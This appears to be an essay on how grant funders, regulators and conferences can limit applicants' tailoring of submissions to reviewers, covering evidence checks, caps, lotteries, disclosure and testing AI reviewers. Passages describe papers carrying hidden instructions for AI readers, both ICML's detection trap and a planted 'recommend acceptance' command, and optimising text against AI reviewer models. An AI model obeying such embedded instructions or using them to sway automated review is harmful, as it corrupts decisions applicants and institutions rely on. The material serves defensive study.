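A regulator with five evaluators cannot keep their identities secret for long, and a patent applicant learns the examiner's name from the first rejection. The institution can still make it less useful to know who the reviewer is. It can check the evidence behind a submission, appoint someone to argue against the submission, limit how often applicants can submit, require them to disclose how they prepared, and test any AI that helps the reviewer. An applicant who knows the reviewer may repair a defect, present the same evidence better or conceal a weakness. Only concealment is clearly worth preventing, and the measures differ in which of these three behaviors they affect.

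### Evidence that is expensive to fake

In the forklift example, the company concealed 30 failures on wet floors by pooling them with 1,800 successful stops on dry ones. An assessor who asks for the record of every trial, including the state of the floor, can find the failures in minutes by sorting the file. An honest company can supply this record with almost no extra work. A company could still delete failures or have AI invent successes, but that would be fraud, whereas the pooled figure was only misleading.

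The assessor could also repeat some of the trials. A forklift that stops too late in 15% of wet-floor trials has a 96% chance of failing at least once in 20 such trials. If the assessor drew the 20 trials at random from the company's mix of wet and dry floors, the chance of seeing a failure would be only 26%. So it is important that the assessor, not the company, chooses the conditions.

Rewriting the submission does not change the 96% figure. AI makes it easy to write well about safe and unsafe products alike, but a braking trial still costs less for a company whose brakes work. That company pays only for the test, while one with bad brakes must also fix them, cheat or hope to pass by luck. Its chance of getting through 50 wet trials by luck is about 3 in 10,000. If repair is the cheapest option, a company that knows what the assessor will test will fix its brakes. Evidence that exists only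 as files, such as survey answers or simulation output, gives weaker protection because AI can easily fabricate it.

The best field evidence for checking comes from the audit experiment in Gujarat. The experiment cut false reports of compliance, but surprise repeat measurements were only one of the changes it made.

Live questions test whether the applicant understands the submission. From October 2026, UKRI is using in-person verification, such as interviews, for higher-risk awards. Applicants can rehearse with a simulated panel, but a real panel that follows up on their answers will probably reach questions they haven't rehearsed. A five-person panel that spends half an hour with each of 100 applicants uses 250 working hours, not counting preparation. Interviews also favour applicants who speak well, so they still reward presentation.

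Reviewers can't verify much of what they are asked to judge. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) sorted ten common criteria by whether reviewers can verify them when they make their decision. Reviewers could check only the completeness of reporting relatively reliably. They could partly check five others, including soundness and reproducibility, and had no reliable way to settle the remaining four, which included novelty and importance. A persuasive but exaggerated account of why a result matters could therefore pass every check of the data.

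Demanding evidence at the start also favours applicants who already have it. In *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, Trattner and LaRosa (2026) imagine a researcher who wants to study how AI news systems serve a small language, for which there is no dataset or agreed measure of success. A rival proposes to study a popular English-language system and already has preliminary results. A panel could reasonably call the English project more feasible, but if panels always choose this way, the small language will stay poorly studied because it lacks earlier research. Funders could reduce this problem by requiring little evidence for small exploratory grants and much more for large ones.

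### Assigning an opponent

A reviewer who reads a well-tailored submission finds few reasons to doubt it. An opponent, meaning a person or AI assigned to find the strongest objections, looks for the reasons for doubt that the applicant left out. Assigning an opponent mainly counters concealment. There is little evidence that this improves decisions, though the outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case illustrates what determined critics can find.

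AI makes it easy to supply an opponent who argues against a submission, but that opponent can also overwhelm the reviewer with minor points. Suppose an AI opponent lists 40 objections to a safety case, two of them serious, and the reviewer has time to investigate ten. If all 40 sound equally plausible and the reviewer picks at random, there is a 56% chance of missing both serious objections. The applicant may benefit, because good answers to the 38 minor objections make the submission look thoroughly tested.

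Some of the objections will also be wrong. A careless human reviewer usually writes something short and vague, as Duan and Li (2026) point out in *TADDLE*, but an AI that has misread a paper writes a long, well-organised review full of invented details. It may complain that a method cannot handle a case that has its own section in the appendix. Duan and Li built a tool that checks a review's claims against the paper. Of the 28 AI-written test reviews, out of 90, that experts had judged deficient, the tool caught about 21, with about two false alarms. Many of the test reviews came from a model told to make particular kinds of mistake, so natural mistakes may be harder to catch.

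Wang and colleagues propose that someone other than the reviewer who wrote an objection should decide how much it counts. That person would check whether evidence supports the objection, whether it interprets the submission correctly, and whether it is serious enough to justify its influence on the decision. They tried a version of this on one borderline paper, with four human supervisors and ChatGPT-5.1. All four supervisors found it easier to check an AI critique than to review a paper in the usual way, while the area chair found the decision neither clearly easier nor clearly harder. The trial was too small to show whether decisions improve.

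A simpler rule would allow the opponent only three objections, ranked by importance, each with the evidence that would settle it. To test whether an AI opponent ranks objections well, an institution has to count serious and minor flaws separately, as the benchmark *PRISM* (2026) does. Such measurements still vary between runs. When the *PRISM* researchers repeated theirs on the same 30 papers with the same instructions, reviews' scores for finding critical flaws correlated at only 0.68 with those from the first run.

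### Caps on applications

Applicants can learn a reviewer's standard by trial and error, and AI drafting lets them try more often. NIH (2025) reported that AI tools had enabled some researchers to submit more than 40 applications in one round. Since September 2025, NIH has limited each lead researcher to six applications a year.

The cap of six applications a year affects few people. According to NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025), only 1.3% of applicants submitted more than that in 2024. If those applicants sent ten each and everyone else averaged 1.5, the cap would remove about 3% of applications. Its main value is probably in preventing it from becoming normal for one person to submit 40 applications a round.

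A cap on submissions encourages researchers to send their best ideas, and any time it saves lets reviewers read each application more carefully. But it does not directly prevent applicants from hiding flaws or reward them for fixing those flaws. It also makes each attempt more valuable, so an applicant with six chances a year has more reason to practise on a reviewer model, which does not count towards the limit. UKRI's plan to fund some priorities through larger and longer awards could have the same side effect, because more money would depend on each application.

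Funders can also bar people from reapplying after a low score, which slows learning from real rejections. On 16 April 2026, the ERC's president announced longer bars, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Painful measures’ to limit resubmissions needed, says ERC head* (2026). Thirteen days later, after researchers objected, the ERC withdrew most of the changes (ERC, 2026). It kept wider restrictions for Synergy Grants, which fund small groups. A low score in one of the individual schemes will also count against applicants for these grants. Synergy applications had risen by 34% in 2026, according to The Brussels Times's *EU research grant applications surge 60% amid €594m funding limit* (2026). Comparing the next Synergy round with the ERC's other schemes should give a rough idea of what such bars achieve.

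Other limits apply to universities. For example, UKRI let each research organisation lead only one application for a recent doctoral training award. *The challenges of grant assessment reform* (Salmon, 2026) cites a review for UKRI which warned that such limits shift work to universities and could add bias, since universities may have less experience of selecting proposals. The limits also mean that applicants must first persuade a committee of colleagues, whose preferences are easy to learn without software.

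Conferences have tied submission rights to reviewing duties. ICML 2026 required anyone with four or more papers to help run the review process. For 2027, ICLR allows each author at most one paper with no author qualified to review. If each paper needs four reviews and each reviewer writes four, adding one reviewer for each additional paper keeps the workload per reviewer steady. Reviewers then have more time to notice concealment than they would under a growing workload, provided the new reviewers are competent.

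### Partial lotteries

A partial lottery reduces the reward for polishing an application. The British Academy, which supports research in the humanities and social sciences, uses one for its Small Research Grants. Experts decide which applications are good enough, and the Academy then draws the winners from those at random.

Suppose 1,000 people apply, 600 pass the quality threshold and 150 of those get a grant. If the experts ranked the applications, a little polish that moved one from 151st place to 150th would turn a rejection into a grant. In the lottery, that polish makes no difference, because every application that passes has a 25% chance. Polish can still lift an application just over the threshold, but that gains it only the 25% chance. Hiding a flaw can also still get an application into the draw, so the lottery does more to counter polish than to counter concealment.

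Around 60% of applicants have passed the threshold in each round, according to the British Academy, and by January 2025 the award-holders came from 112 institutions. Early results in the academy's *‘Promising’ results from first year of innovative grant awarding trial* (2023) suggested that the lottery could make award-holders more diverse in ethnicity and institution. Applications also rose from about 600 a round to more than 1,100. Better odds for outsiders may have attracted some of the additional applicants, but other funders also saw large increases. Experts must assess every additional application against the threshold, which uses up some of the time the lottery saves. The academy's figures do not show whether applicants now spend less effort on tailoring or whether the research is any better.

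### What applicants could disclose

Most disclosure rules so far concern AI drafting. NIH does not accept applications that AI has substantially developed, and it may suspend or end a grant if it detects this later. The University of California, San Francisco, requires lead researchers to certify that they have complied, according to its *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications*. Conferences tend to permit AI and ask for details. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires every paper to include a section, not counted towards the page limit, on how the authors used AI.

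Such a declaration says little about tailoring. One researcher may have used AI to correct her English and another to remove every sign of a weak experiment, and both could truthfully report that AI helped with the writing. Someone who conceals a weakness by hand has nothing to declare. Other duties would tell reviewers more:

| The applicant discloses | The reviewer learns | Prospects for enforcement |
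|---|---|---|
| AI drafting | Little about tailoring | Poor, because detectors miss well-edited text |
| Use of a reviewer model | Whether the applicant predicted this reviewer's reactions | Poor, unless a vendor's records come to light |
| Rejected drafts | What the applicant removed or softened | Fair where a regulator can inspect company files |
| Earlier failed submissions | Which objections the applicant has already faced | Good within one institution, harder across several |
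| Failed tests | How many attempts came before the successful one | Good if the applicant must register each test in advance |

Earlier failed submissions are probably the best place to start, since the institution often has them already. If a journal turned down a paper because it lacked an important comparison, the next reviewer could check whether the authors have made the comparison or only rewritten the paragraph to hide the gap. ICLR makes this easier by revealing author names on every paper after review, including rejected ones. A reviewer who knows about an earlier rejection may expect a bad paper, so an editor could withhold the old reviews until the new reviewer has written a first opinion.

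If a developer had to register each attempt at a safety test before running it, a regulator would see, for example, one pass in five attempts rather than only the pass.

Requiring companies to submit their rejected drafts would achieve little, because nobody has time to read 200 of them, but requiring companies to keep the drafts could still matter after an accident. If the forklift company's third draft discussed wet floors and its seventh did not, the company could hardly claim it had never thought of wet floors. Companies could avoid this by discussing awkward points only in conversation, and lawyers would object to revealing confidential advice.

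ICLR already applies a similar idea to reviewers. For the 2027 conference, reviewers must write an initial report without AI, and ICLR treats a substantial mismatch between that report and the final review as misrepresentation. ICLR also asks reviewers who polish a review with AI to share everything they typed into the AI tool.

### What enforcement can catch

ICML 2026 enforced a ban on AI use by some of its reviewers. As Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) explain in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, the organisers hid instructions in each paper that told any AI reading it to include two particular phrases in the review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a human reviewer would be extremely unlikely to use both by chance. They flagged 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI, and rejected 497 papers linked to 398 of those people, about 2% of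 all submissions. The organisers put the chance of even one false accusation at 0.0001.

Agarwal and colleagues admit that the trap was easy to avoid. It probably caught only reviewers who gave the whole file to an AI and copied its answer. In the later survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used AI. By comparison, the 506 caught would be about 6% of reviewers under the ban, if the ban covered half of ICML's roughly 17,000 reviewers. The penalty presumably also affected some co-authors who had broken no rule.

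The organisers could set this trap because they controlled the file that reviewers received. Applicants write their own files, so the same method could not detect an applicant's use of a reviewer model. Rules on what applicants do in private will depend mostly on honesty and on severe penalties for the few who get caught.

### Testing AI reviewers

An institution that uses AI to review submissions can look for the AI's weaknesses before applicants do. The basic test for whether presentation affects scores compares the scores of two versions of a submission that differ only in wording. Yang and colleagues propose that conferences automate reviewing only if such edits leave the scores unchanged.

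The test has to account for AI reviewers being inconsistent even when a paper hasn't changed. In Macharla Vasu and colleagues' comparison of confident and cautious wording, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted only the confident version of 21.0% of papers and only the cautious version of 2.8%. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the figures were 15.1% and 10.1%. Gemini's scores for an unchanged paper also varied more than twice as much as Claude's, so much of the difference between its decisions on the two versions was noise. Subtracting the cautious-only figure from the confident-only figure gives a bias toward confident wording of about 18 percentage points for Claude and 5 for Gemini, a wider gap than in the confident-only figures.

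A test that finds no bias may be too weak to detect it. To rule this out for their comparison of native and non-native writing styles, Macharla Vasu and colleagues told three AI reviewers to give weight to linguistic style, and the test detected the resulting bias in all three. The two versions being compared also need to be equivalent. On an automatic measure of factual consistency with the original paper, confident versions scored 0.965 out of 1 and cautious ones 0.895, so heavy hedging may have changed some of the claims.

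An AI reviewer can also pass a rewording test even if it can't tell good papers from bad ones. Qwen3 VL gave papers about 8 out of 10 on average, and the acceptance threshold was 4.5, so rewording almost never changed its decision. An institution should therefore also plant serious flaws in some submissions and check that the reviewer scores them lower.

Splitting the judgement into many small checks may make AI reviewers harder to influence. *RubricReviewer* (2026) does this, tying each check to something specific in the paper. When the researchers inserted a command to recommend acceptance, the average rating it gave rose by 0.02 points, compared with 0.10 to 1.03 for the other systems. But the test used a single fixed command, and an author who rewords the visible text and rescores it hundreds of times might still find wording that works.

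Some institutions may want AI to grade the human reviewers as well. *Judging a Review by its Cover* (2026) tested 29 AI measures of review quality on 4,044 rewordings of 674 human reviews. Rewording changed the scores enough to matter on all but a few of the measures. If conferences rewarded reviewers according to such grades, reviewers would have a reason to tailor their reviews too.

UKRI plans to begin by comparing an AI's conclusions on past applications with the decisions people made. Those applicants had little reason to tailor their proposals to an AI, and agreement could fall once applicants do. UKRI could estimate the fall by adding versions of the same applications optimised for the AI to the trial. It should also compare the AI with both individual reviewers and final panels. In Yusuf's study, the best small model's correlation with individual panel members was only 0.14, compared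 with 0.38 between panel members.

Many policies in force in 2026 instead leave the judgement to people. ERC's *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026) forbids reviewers from using AI to summarise or assess a proposal, even on their own computers, though they may use it to polish their language. NIH bans reviewers from using AI at all in their critiques. ICML let some reviewers use AI to understand papers and promised in its *LLM Policy* to compensate for any systematic difference between them and those barred from using it. Bans protect applicants from a biased AI only if reviewers obey them. A reviewer who secretly breaks a ban will use whatever model is convenient, which the institution will never have tested.

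### Private models and public rules

An institution can make optimisation harder by not revealing which AI model it uses, since only part of the gain in Kaneko's experiment carried over to other models. This may help less in practice because there are few leading models, and an applicant could optimise a text against all of them.

Secret criteria are harder to defend. Applicants cannot fix a defect without knowing that it counts, or challenge a rejection without knowing the reason. Well-connected applicants will probably learn the criteria from former reviewers, which leaves everyone else at a disadvantage, as in the experiments with loan data.

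Applicants have a strong claim to know the standard, but a much weaker one to know when and how the institution will check their compliance. In Gujarat, the pollution limits were public, but technicians visited unannounced. A conference could likewise publish its criteria in full, score papers with a known AI reviewer and then rescore a random sample with a private one. If authors had optimised their papers for the known reviewer, the private one would tend to give them lower scores.

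Suppose optimisation adds one point to a paper's score from the known reviewer and, in line with Kaneko's results, 0.3 to 0.6 points to its score from the private one. The gap of 0.4 to 0.7 points is too small to accuse anyone, since an AI reviewer's scores for the same paper often vary by half a point between runs and two models may disagree. But the conference could get a good estimate of how much optimisation was going on by averaging the gap over a few hundred papers and comparing it with the gap for papers from before authors could optimise. After making its decisions, the conference could reveal the private model so that authors could check how it had scored their papers. It could then choose a new private model for the following year.
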